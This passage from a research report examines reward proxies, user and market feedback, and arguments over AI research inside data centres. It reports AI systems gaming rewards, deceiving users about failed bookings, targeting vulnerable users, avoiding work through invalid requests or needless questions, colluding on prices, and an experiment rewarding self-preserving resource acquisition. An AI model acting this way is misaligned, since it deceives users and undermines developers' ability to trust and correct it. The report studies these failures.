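| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

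The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The incomplete reward seems to be responsible, because when Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The models had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time limits and didn't have to use the answers. A programmer who used the faulty code would have had more chances to find the fault.

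### A model that treated some users differently

Feedback from users can also depend on who they are, so training on it can teach a model to behave differently towards different people. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.

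In another task, simulated users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. Only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Average scores hide this behaviour. In an invented example, encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users, and the model treats everyone else as before. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2%.

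The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it discouraged people from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

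The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Many real products remember earlier conversations, which can give a model the information it needs to target users. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

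### Training on what users do

Cursor trains on its users' actions, which are harder to give out of politeness than a rating. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

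0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. Looking only at the acceptance rate would have suggested a large increase in useful suggestions.

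Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs its own tests to check that nothing has become much worse. It can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which might explain part of the fall in dissatisfaction.

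Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. To use a tool, for instance to read a file, it has to write a request in a valid form. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid requests, and the model began sending them on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

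In the second, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited, so it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Cursor wanted Tab to do nothing when unsure, but the same option let Composer avoid the work it was meant to do.

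Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because people who need a task done will react when it isn't, and each attempted hack then works like a bug report. This is an advantage over a fixed test, where cheating only raises the score. But a reward based on users' behaviour had encouraged the unnecessary questions, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring its data. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt.

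Cursor still relies on artificial tasks too. It used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for the earlier Composer 2, and these tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking.

### Leaderboards that count votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects preferences in public. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

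πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the leaderboard's scale, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

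Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company that may publish the higher of two scores benefits from that margin. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly the same as for the identical copies, the higher score of two equally good models will be about 6 points too high on average. The highest of 10 scores will be about 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points.

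The main dispute was over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The advantage from luck disappears if Arena scores the chosen version on new votes only. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

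Arena's April 2026 rules still allow any company to test several versions of a model privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its public release.

The other advantage of private testing is that a company learns what Arena's visitors ask and like, and fresh votes don't remove it. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. They also trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of that data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't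 measure the effect on human votes.

Arena's operators see no harm in companies adapting to voters. According to The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the target skill is giving answers that people like, but less convincing if it is giving correct answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training against the general reward model, which was trained on Arena votes, raised approval by 9.4 points with hardly any gain in correctness.

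### When users correct a proxy

User feedback comes closest to ground truth when users see a failure soon after it happens and are affected by it themselves. For example, when code suggested by an AI system crashes, the programmer sees the crash within seconds and can't continue without dealing with it. Deleting the suggestion is therefore strong evidence that the code was bad.

If any condition is missing, the feedback may be another proxy. People who receive flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn that it was bad. A traveller with a false booking will find out and suffer for it, but only after rating the conversation. A visitor to Arena can choose between two answers immediately but loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. Customers spend money on a product but may not be able to see its faults ("Feedback from customers and markets").

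A developer can sometimes collect feedback later, for example by asking the traveller for a rating after the trip or checking whether an accepted edit is still in the project a month later. Henley recommends recording what users write in place of a rejected suggestion, which gives the developer an example of what the users wanted. Keeping one of these measures out of both training and the choice between versions also helps, because the developer can then use it to check the others.

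As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects users to return only every few hours and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect these judgments to be rarer but clearer. They will be clearer if the user can tell whether the result works, but checking a week of an agent's work takes far longer than checking one suggested line. A user who approves the work after a quick look is much like Wen's evaluators, who had 10 minutes.

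## Feedback from customers and markets

A purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a high rating is, because a customer has to give up money to buy something, while a user can rate an answer at no cost. Reed argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate this evidence in advance, because the data needed to learn many skills does not exist until people in a market make their choices. Reed considers this argument more speculative than the one about incomplete tests.

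Reed calls the point Hayekian and credits an earlier version to the economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises argued that a state that owned every factory and machine could not work out the cheapest way to make anything. Nobody would buy or sell machines, so they would have no prices, and a planner could not tell whether a method that used more steel and less labour saved money. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) added that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If a source of tin runs out, the price rises and manufacturers elsewhere use less, without needing to know why.

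That scattered knowledge already exists, so a system that could collect it could use it. Reed's claim is closer to Hayek's later lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), which treats competition as a way to discover facts that nobody would otherwise know. The socialist economist Oskar Lange had replied to Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them in response to shortages and lowering them in response to surpluses. Lange's board would not need private factory owners, but it would still have to watch how real people responded to its prices.

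### Which facts does a market create?

A fact can be predictable before it exists. Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's temperature well because they can measure its causes and check their forecasts every day. How well a simulator can predict people's choices depends on how much can be learned about the causes of those choices from past records, and that varies from choice to choice.

| What a seller wants to know | Could past records supply it? |
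|---|---|
| Typical weekly drink sales at an office | Largely, while conditions stay the same |
| Sales at a price nobody has charged | Only by extrapolation |
| Demand for a new kind of product | Poorly, since buyers may not have formed a preference |
| A rival's response to a new price | Not reliably, since the rival has yet to decide |

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates vending machines using six months of orders from 99 real machines, covering 220,128 items. To test the simulator, the researchers estimated customers' behaviour from earlier records and simulated a later eight-week period at 67 machines. Total simulated sales were within 0.7% of the real total. Predictions for a single machine in a single week were much less accurate, with errors that added up to 47% of sales, but this was still better than the 56% error from repeating each machine's average from the previous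 four weeks.

The records did not settle how customers respond to prices. Shi and colleagues assumed values for the *price elasticity*, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and did not validate them. The assumption matters a great deal to a seller. In a simple market with a constant elasticity ε and a cost of c per item, the most profitable price is

cε / (ε − 1)

For a drink that costs the company 3 yuan, this gives a best price of 5.14 yuan if ε is 2.4 and 4.20 yuan if ε is 3.5, the ends of the researchers' assumed range. If real customers had an elasticity of 1.5, the best price would be 9 yuan. An agent that practised in the simulator would learn the best price for the assumed elasticity, and its simulated profits would not reveal the mistake. The vending company could find the true elasticity by varying prices at random, but it would have to do this with real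 buyers.

Reed is therefore right that some information comes only from a market, but the argument doesn't cover everything a seller needs to know. It is strongest for new products and for prices that depend on what other people decide next.

### An AI shopkeeper in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has run simulated and real shops. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes its first simulation, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. OpenAI's GPT-4o invents a reference price, a base level of sales and an elasticity for each product, and a formula uses these to calculate expected sales. If the base level is 10 cans a day and the elasticity is 2, pricing a can 10% above the reference reduces expected sales to 8, before adjustments for the weather,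 the day of the week and the variety on offer.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its results varied widely. In one run, the model treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee continued.

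A newer model did worse with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves. Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It gave employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. It announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

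The simulated customers could respond to a price only by buying more or less. They couldn't ask for a discount, make up a reason for one, or start a trend of requesting tungsten. The two results are not a controlled comparison, because the models, goods and tools differed. Anthropic's employees also enjoyed trying to make the shopkeeper misbehave. But the real shop exposed a weakness that the simulation could not measure. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

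Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, and reports that no agent made a meaningful profit. One customer persuaded an agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. These scores in effect became a new proxy, which the agent seemed to prioritise over profit. It gave one customer a trust score of 10 out of 10 while agreeing to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

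Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer Claude models and added better tools, new instructions and a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

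Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system. Futurism reports that the newsroom's machine started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock. The shop's earlier profits, made when customers were losing interest in cheating it, did not carry over to the reporters, who were keen to try.

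Andon Labs used what it had learned from real shops to decide which problems to add to the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The use of lessons from real shops supports a modest form of Reed's argument, but every later model can practise on those problems without a shop, which limits how far the argument goes.

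### A store and a café open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human staff serve customers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that within two weeks of the opening, Luna predicted a profit in three months, though the founders thought this unlikely.

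After five months, Luna had about $60,000 left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the store's revenue at about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had to pay for the AI model alone. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Slashdot quotes a reporter who visited the store and found no other customers and little that anyone would need.

Market results showed that Luna's forecast was wrong, which is feedback that an isolated system lacks. They give much less information about why it failed. New shops often lose money at first, some of the missing cash went into stock that may still sell, and no person ran a similar store nearby for comparison. Sales records show that few people bought the book, but not whether the cause was the price, the location or the choice of book.

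Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that Mona noticed unsold pastries going to waste in the summer and stopped ordering fresh food altogether. By November, customers were asking for food at lunchtime and leaving. Stopping the orders ended the waste but also lost the café sales, and a till does not record what customers would have bought if the food had been there.

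Simulation can reproduce this mistake, so a developer would not need a real café to learn that low waste is a poor proxy for running one well. In the trials by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days and wasted only 0.16% of its stock, less than any of the other four models. But a machine under its control was completely empty about a quarter of the time. It finished with 103,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a simple stock-control program that wasted almost as little. GPT-6.1 Sol wasted more and finished with 309,000.

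### Six models trading with real money

Financial markets give results much faster than shops do. Live trading also avoids testing a model on historical prices, which it may have memorised during training. In late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about 17 days, in a trial called *Alpha Arena* (2025). The models received the same instructions and market data and could borrow to make larger bets. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost about 31% to 63%.

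Luck could easily explain the winner's gain. Suppose a trader has no skill, and borrowing makes the account rise or fall by about 7% on a typical day. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of the return is about

7% × √17 ≈ 29%

If six such traders act independently and pay no fees, there is a 78% chance that at least one gains more than 22%. The six models lost about 28% on average, which is harder to attribute to chance, and trading costs would contribute to such a loss. But the models traded the same few currencies in the same weeks, so their results were not independent.

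A longer trial would help, but only slowly. Investors measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return from year to year. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is good, needs about four years for the average excess return to be two standard errors above zero. Reaching that level in 17 days would require a ratio of about 9. In four years, a developer would have replaced the model many times, and other traders might have copied the strategy and removed the profit.

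Live trading includes costs that a simulation may omit, such as fees and the effect of a large order on the price. The account balance also accurately records how much money a model made. But 17 days of trading provide very little evidence about whether the model would make money again.

### When revenue is a proxy

Even a precise measurement of revenue may not measure what a developer wants. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences in three settings: selling products, campaigning for election and posting on social media. The models wrote competing messages, and other language models played the audience and chose between them. In one training method the models learned from the winning messages, and in another they also learned from the audience's comments.

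The headline results were relative changes after training.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in unwanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

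This happened despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. The simulated buyers never received a product, so they could not return it, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. Real buyers punish some deception in these ways, so the figures can't be taken as estimates of what would happen to a real seller. They show that rewarding persuasion can favour deception when the audience can't check the message.

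When an advertisement misleads buyers, revenue can rise while their total benefit falls. Suppose an honest advertisement sells 50 items at $10 each to people for whom each item is worth $15. Revenue is $500, and the buyers are better off by $250 in total. A misleading advertisement sells the same 50 items and ten more, to people for whom the item turns out to be worth $4. Revenue rises to $600, but the buyers' total benefit falls to $190. If the new buyers don't find out before the developer chooses between the advertisements, the misleading one will look better in the sales data.

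Revenue can also rise because someone else is made worse off. In a simulated competition between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If the agreement had held, the sellers could have earned more without serving anyone better. Luna's staff could also be made worse off. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law, and the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests, as etailment notes. Selecting shopkeepers by profit alone would favour those models.

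Profit is ground truth for skill at making money by any means, but it is an incomplete proxy for skill at running a shop that benefits its customers and treats its staff lawfully.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

A developer who accepts a sale or a win as the right measure still has to collect enough of them. Suppose two versions of a system each produce n independent outcomes, with success rates close to p. The standard error of the difference between their observed rates is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs d to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

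n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 10,000 outcomes for each version (16 × 0.25/0.02²). Halving the difference to one percentage point quadruples that number to 40,000.

If 100,000 customers a day reach an online shop's checkout page and half of them complete a purchase, the shop can show each version to a random half of the customers and collect the 20,000 outcomes in under five hours. For a system that advises presidential candidates, 20,000 American elections would take 80,000 years. Detecting even a rise in its candidates' win rate from 50% to 90% would take about 21 elections for each version, or 168 years in total.

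The votes in an election aren't independent tests of a campaign, however many there are, because every voter responds to the same candidates and the same economy. A campaign can test an advertisement on thousands of voters, but their reactions are a proxy for winning. Similarly, a thousand purchases at one shop are good evidence about that shop but much weaker evidence about how its manager would do at another.

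For an outcome measured in money, the corresponding formula is n ≈ 16σ²/d², where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose yearly profits vary between otherwise similar shops with a standard deviation of $30,000, and a developer wants to detect an improvement of $10,000. It needs 144 shops for each version. With the budget that Luna received, that would require $14.4 million of starting capital per version. Opening the shops at the same time saves years of waiting, but no number of shops makes a year's profit available sooner. ("The dispute over AI research confined to a data centre" takes up what such delays mean for the speed of AI progress.)

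Delay also makes it harder to tell which change caused a result. Anthropic changed Claudius's model, tools and instructions over several months, while its customers changed their behaviour. With enough shops, a developer could assign versions of the system to them at random, as in the A/B tests of chat products, so that other influences balance out on average. But randomisation works less well when the versions affect each other. If a shop cuts its prices and draws customers from a nearby shop run by the other version, the difference in their sales overstates how much cutting prices everywhere would help.

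The market may also respond after the test has ended. A shop that tries cutting the price of a drink from $3 to $2.50 may gain customers for two weeks, until its neighbour does the same. A two-week trial would measure that period correctly but give the wrong answer about the following year, however many customers it included.

### Can an environment replace the market?

If real outcomes are hard to obtain, a developer might build an environment that supplies consequences automatically. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) propose selecting an AI system's behaviour only by whether it gains the resources the system needs to persist. They chose storage space, which a system could use to keep copies of itself and its training data. They argue that this makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, because a trick that doesn't help the system survive uses up storage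 the system depends on.

In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs to explore a network of simulated computers and free up space. The researchers trained the model on the attempts that gained space, then repeated the process. In separate tests, the original model gained an average of 5.2 gigabytes per run. The average rose to 18.1 gigabytes after one round of training and 25.6 after twelve, so most of the improvement came in the first round. In the longer runs that produced the training data, the average peaked at 28.7 gigabytes after six rounds and ended at 23.8.

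The computers were software containers that the researchers generated, and the model's existence never depended on its success. The researchers measured the space, chose the training data and replaced each version on schedule. They also instructed the model to find and free space. The reward accurately measured one narrow skill, much like a program's running time, but it didn't measure whether freeing the space was a good idea. If the model broke the network, the software generated a new one. A company would regard the loss of its files as a serious failure, but in this environment the loss harmed nobody.

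Dodgson and colleagues suggest that money could replace storage as the reward. This would connect the system to real consequences, but it would also bring back the problem of revenue earned by deception or at other people's expense. Survival shows that a behaviour is rewarded in a particular environment, but the developer may not have wanted that behaviour.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) studies how agents improve when an environment gives them plenty of feedback. It has 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific problems, formal proofs, games and office work, which took human experts 57 hours on average. Agents worked on each for at least 12 hours, for a total of about 38,000 hours. They could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed the curve

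S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ𝒹/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the score the curve approaches, tₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which it reaches half that score, and β controls how steeply it rises. If Sₘₐₓ is 60, tₘᵢ𝒹 is two hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 45 after six and 51 after twelve.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. The fit is useful for forecasting, but its precision is less surprising because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging 134 such records smooths out the plateaus and sudden jumps in individual tasks. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the data barely distinguish between the formulas.

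*EdgeBench* describes its tasks as "real world", and many use real research data or large existing programs. Some can be checked against ground truth, since Lean can check a proof and a computer can time a program. But the office tasks rely on scoring guides and simulated client reviews, and no task has a paying customer, a competitor who responds or consequences that appear months later. The same judge also advised an agent and recorded its score, so some of the late gains may not hold under a different judge.

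Keeping the best score so far also requires a judge that can score every version quickly and cheaply. Luna has no such judge. It has to try two pricing policies on customers to find out which is better, and the customers it loses may not come back.

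## The dispute over AI research confined to a data centre

Some forecasters expect AI to become far more capable with no customers and little other outside feedback. They argue that once AI systems can do all of an AI company's research, each model will build a better successor, and progress will speed up inside the data centre. This loop is called a *software intelligence explosion* when better software alone drives it and the supply of chips hardly grows. Reed quotes a prediction from AI 2027, a well-known forecast, that AI systems will be far better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of coding being fully automated.

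Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce a system that can also run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease.

### Reed's premises

Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they practise. Their abilities are very uneven. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were far from able to practise law, and they kept losing at tic-tac-toe. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for training, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure. Reed accepts that such training may generalise better than this suggests, but thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now if it did.

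The next premise is that companies lack the data to train models in most skills. The internet holds plenty of writing about negotiation or management but few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. A model trained on commentary learns to write advice that sounds good. Coding is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed calls the premise partly a guess.

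An obvious answer is to improve *sample efficiency*, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. There is a lot of room to improve. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion, a model gets about 500,000 times as much text as a person.

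Patel argues that larger models can't close this gap. A standard formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides computing power between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is tiny compared with 500,000. To learn as efficiently as people do, AI would therefore need a different algorithm. According to Patel, AI companies plan to have automated researchers find one.

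Reed replies that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency is useless for a task with no data. Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. One reason is that some information doesn't exist until people in a market make their choices. The other is the measurement problem. If Claude 8 wrote its own election simulator, its mistakes about voters would affect both the practice and the test. Reed's main evidence here is METR's study of maintainers and AI-written patches.

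Reed concludes that AI can become superintelligent in most fields only by working in the real economy. A company could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras, but Reed thinks this would also be slow and expensive.

Reed credits earlier versions of the argument to Patel and to Herbie Bradley, who warned against treating AI companies as sealed boxes in which AI can improve without outside help. Bradley also suggested that the tasks in an economy change as AI takes over some of them, so old data go out of date.

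Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, focused on *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving on the job. Patel compared current models to a series of saxophone students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves written notes for the next. Once models can learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learn, which Patel called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Patel wrote that this could happen even if there is no software intelligence explosion. Reed overstates the claim by citing Patel as writing that it is necessary.

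### Davidson's reply

The most detailed answer to these arguments is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson of Forethought. Davidson agrees that a trained model generalises poorly from one field to another, but argues that the algorithm that trained it generalises well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network for either game. Engineers designed the Transformer architecture for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory.

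On this view, an isolated research system has to find an algorithm that could learn politics or medicine quickly once it has some data, but it doesn't have to master those subjects itself. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, but expects some combination of methods, including better learning within a single long session, to succeed.

The examples support Davidson's claim about algorithms, but in each case the feedback came from the new field. AlphaZero learned Go from wins and losses determined by the rules of the game, and researchers trained image models on images. An algorithm that can learn medicine still needs data on which patients recovered. The examples are also all successes, and learning methods that never worked outside their first field are less well known.

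Self-driving cars are a less encouraging case. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that these cars developed in a similar way to AlphaZero, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints slowed every round of learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo, after more than 15 years and 200 million driverless miles, maintains that better AI alone is not enough. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since a shortcut would erase its lead. And a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a much better algorithm might not need 15 years.

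Learning on the job also requires a system to recognise when it has done well. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by thezvi, reproduces a response to Patel in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt names two weaknesses of current models. They are sample efficiency and verifying their own work in a way that holds up when they optimise against it. The second is the problem in the experiments on self-judged training. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses matters of degree and says models are improving on both. But Davidson's examples of transfer concern only how a system learns from feedback, and don't show that it could judge its own work in a field that provides no feedback.

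### Is AI research a task with ground truth?

Davidson points out that an AI company has complete access to one real task, AI research. If its agents are bad at some part of the work, the company can watch them fail, write better tests and train on the results. It doesn't need a simulator, because the experiments are real.

This is a good answer for much of AI research. A company can time a training run, measure a model's loss, and check whether an agent's experiment ran correctly. But the research aims to build a better model, and how the company measures "better" depends on what it wants the model to do. The company can find out whether the model is a better AI researcher by trying it out in its own laboratory, but to find out whether it is also a better doctor, the company must rely on a test or an outside trial.

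Some of the research is also hard to score. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI research is not a closed system with simple verification, and that agents tend to run rapid cycles of trial and error on narrow signals such as loss. His example is a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions that also improved its mathematics. His team found this by luck, and nobody could have found it by optimising a score for instruction-following. Since Lambert wrote in 2025, the agents described earlier in this report have made real gains on research problems, mostly ones with a clear metric.

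Reed also objects, according to Transformer, that AI research depends on many skills that people learn from experience, including research taste, running huge computing clusters and making chips. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Chipmaking matters less for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses roughly the chips that already exist.

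### What tests on digital tasks can establish

Davidson proposes a way to find algorithms that transfer. The system develops a learning method on some digital tasks, tests it on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeats this until a method transfers well. For example, it might develop the method on coding and mathematics, then test it on the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and awkward government computer systems.

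Success on such a varied set would be good evidence that the method is general. A learning algorithm, like the short training methods in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, also has little room to memorise the incidental details of particular tasks.

But the choice of tasks is itself a proxy. World of Warcraft and accounting software look very different, but in both, a computer can record what happened, usually soon after each action, and the system can start again after a mistake. An election campaign has opponents who adapt, gives a clear result only at the end, and can't be replayed. An algorithm that relies on fast feedback and repeated attempts could pass every digital test and still fail at politics. Adding more digital tasks with the same features would not reveal this weakness.

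The system could partly correct for this by delaying the result of each game for a simulated year, allowing only one attempt, and adding opponents that learn. If the algorithm coped with all of these, it would be more likely to cope with a political campaign. In medicine, the system could also test itself on old patient records with known diagnoses. But neither test would show how real voters respond to a new message or how patients respond to a new drug.

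If the system keeps changing its algorithm until it does well on the held-out tasks, those tasks become a validation set. It then needs other tasks that it hasn't used in the search, and the real tasks are the obvious candidates.

"A few" real tasks would not establish much by themselves. If tasks are drawn at random, k successes in a row give 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 0.05^(1/k), as calculated earlier. For three tasks, that rate is only 37%. Establishing a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row. Digital tests and knowledge of how the algorithm works could justify more confidence, but only on the assumption that the real tasks resemble the digital ones.

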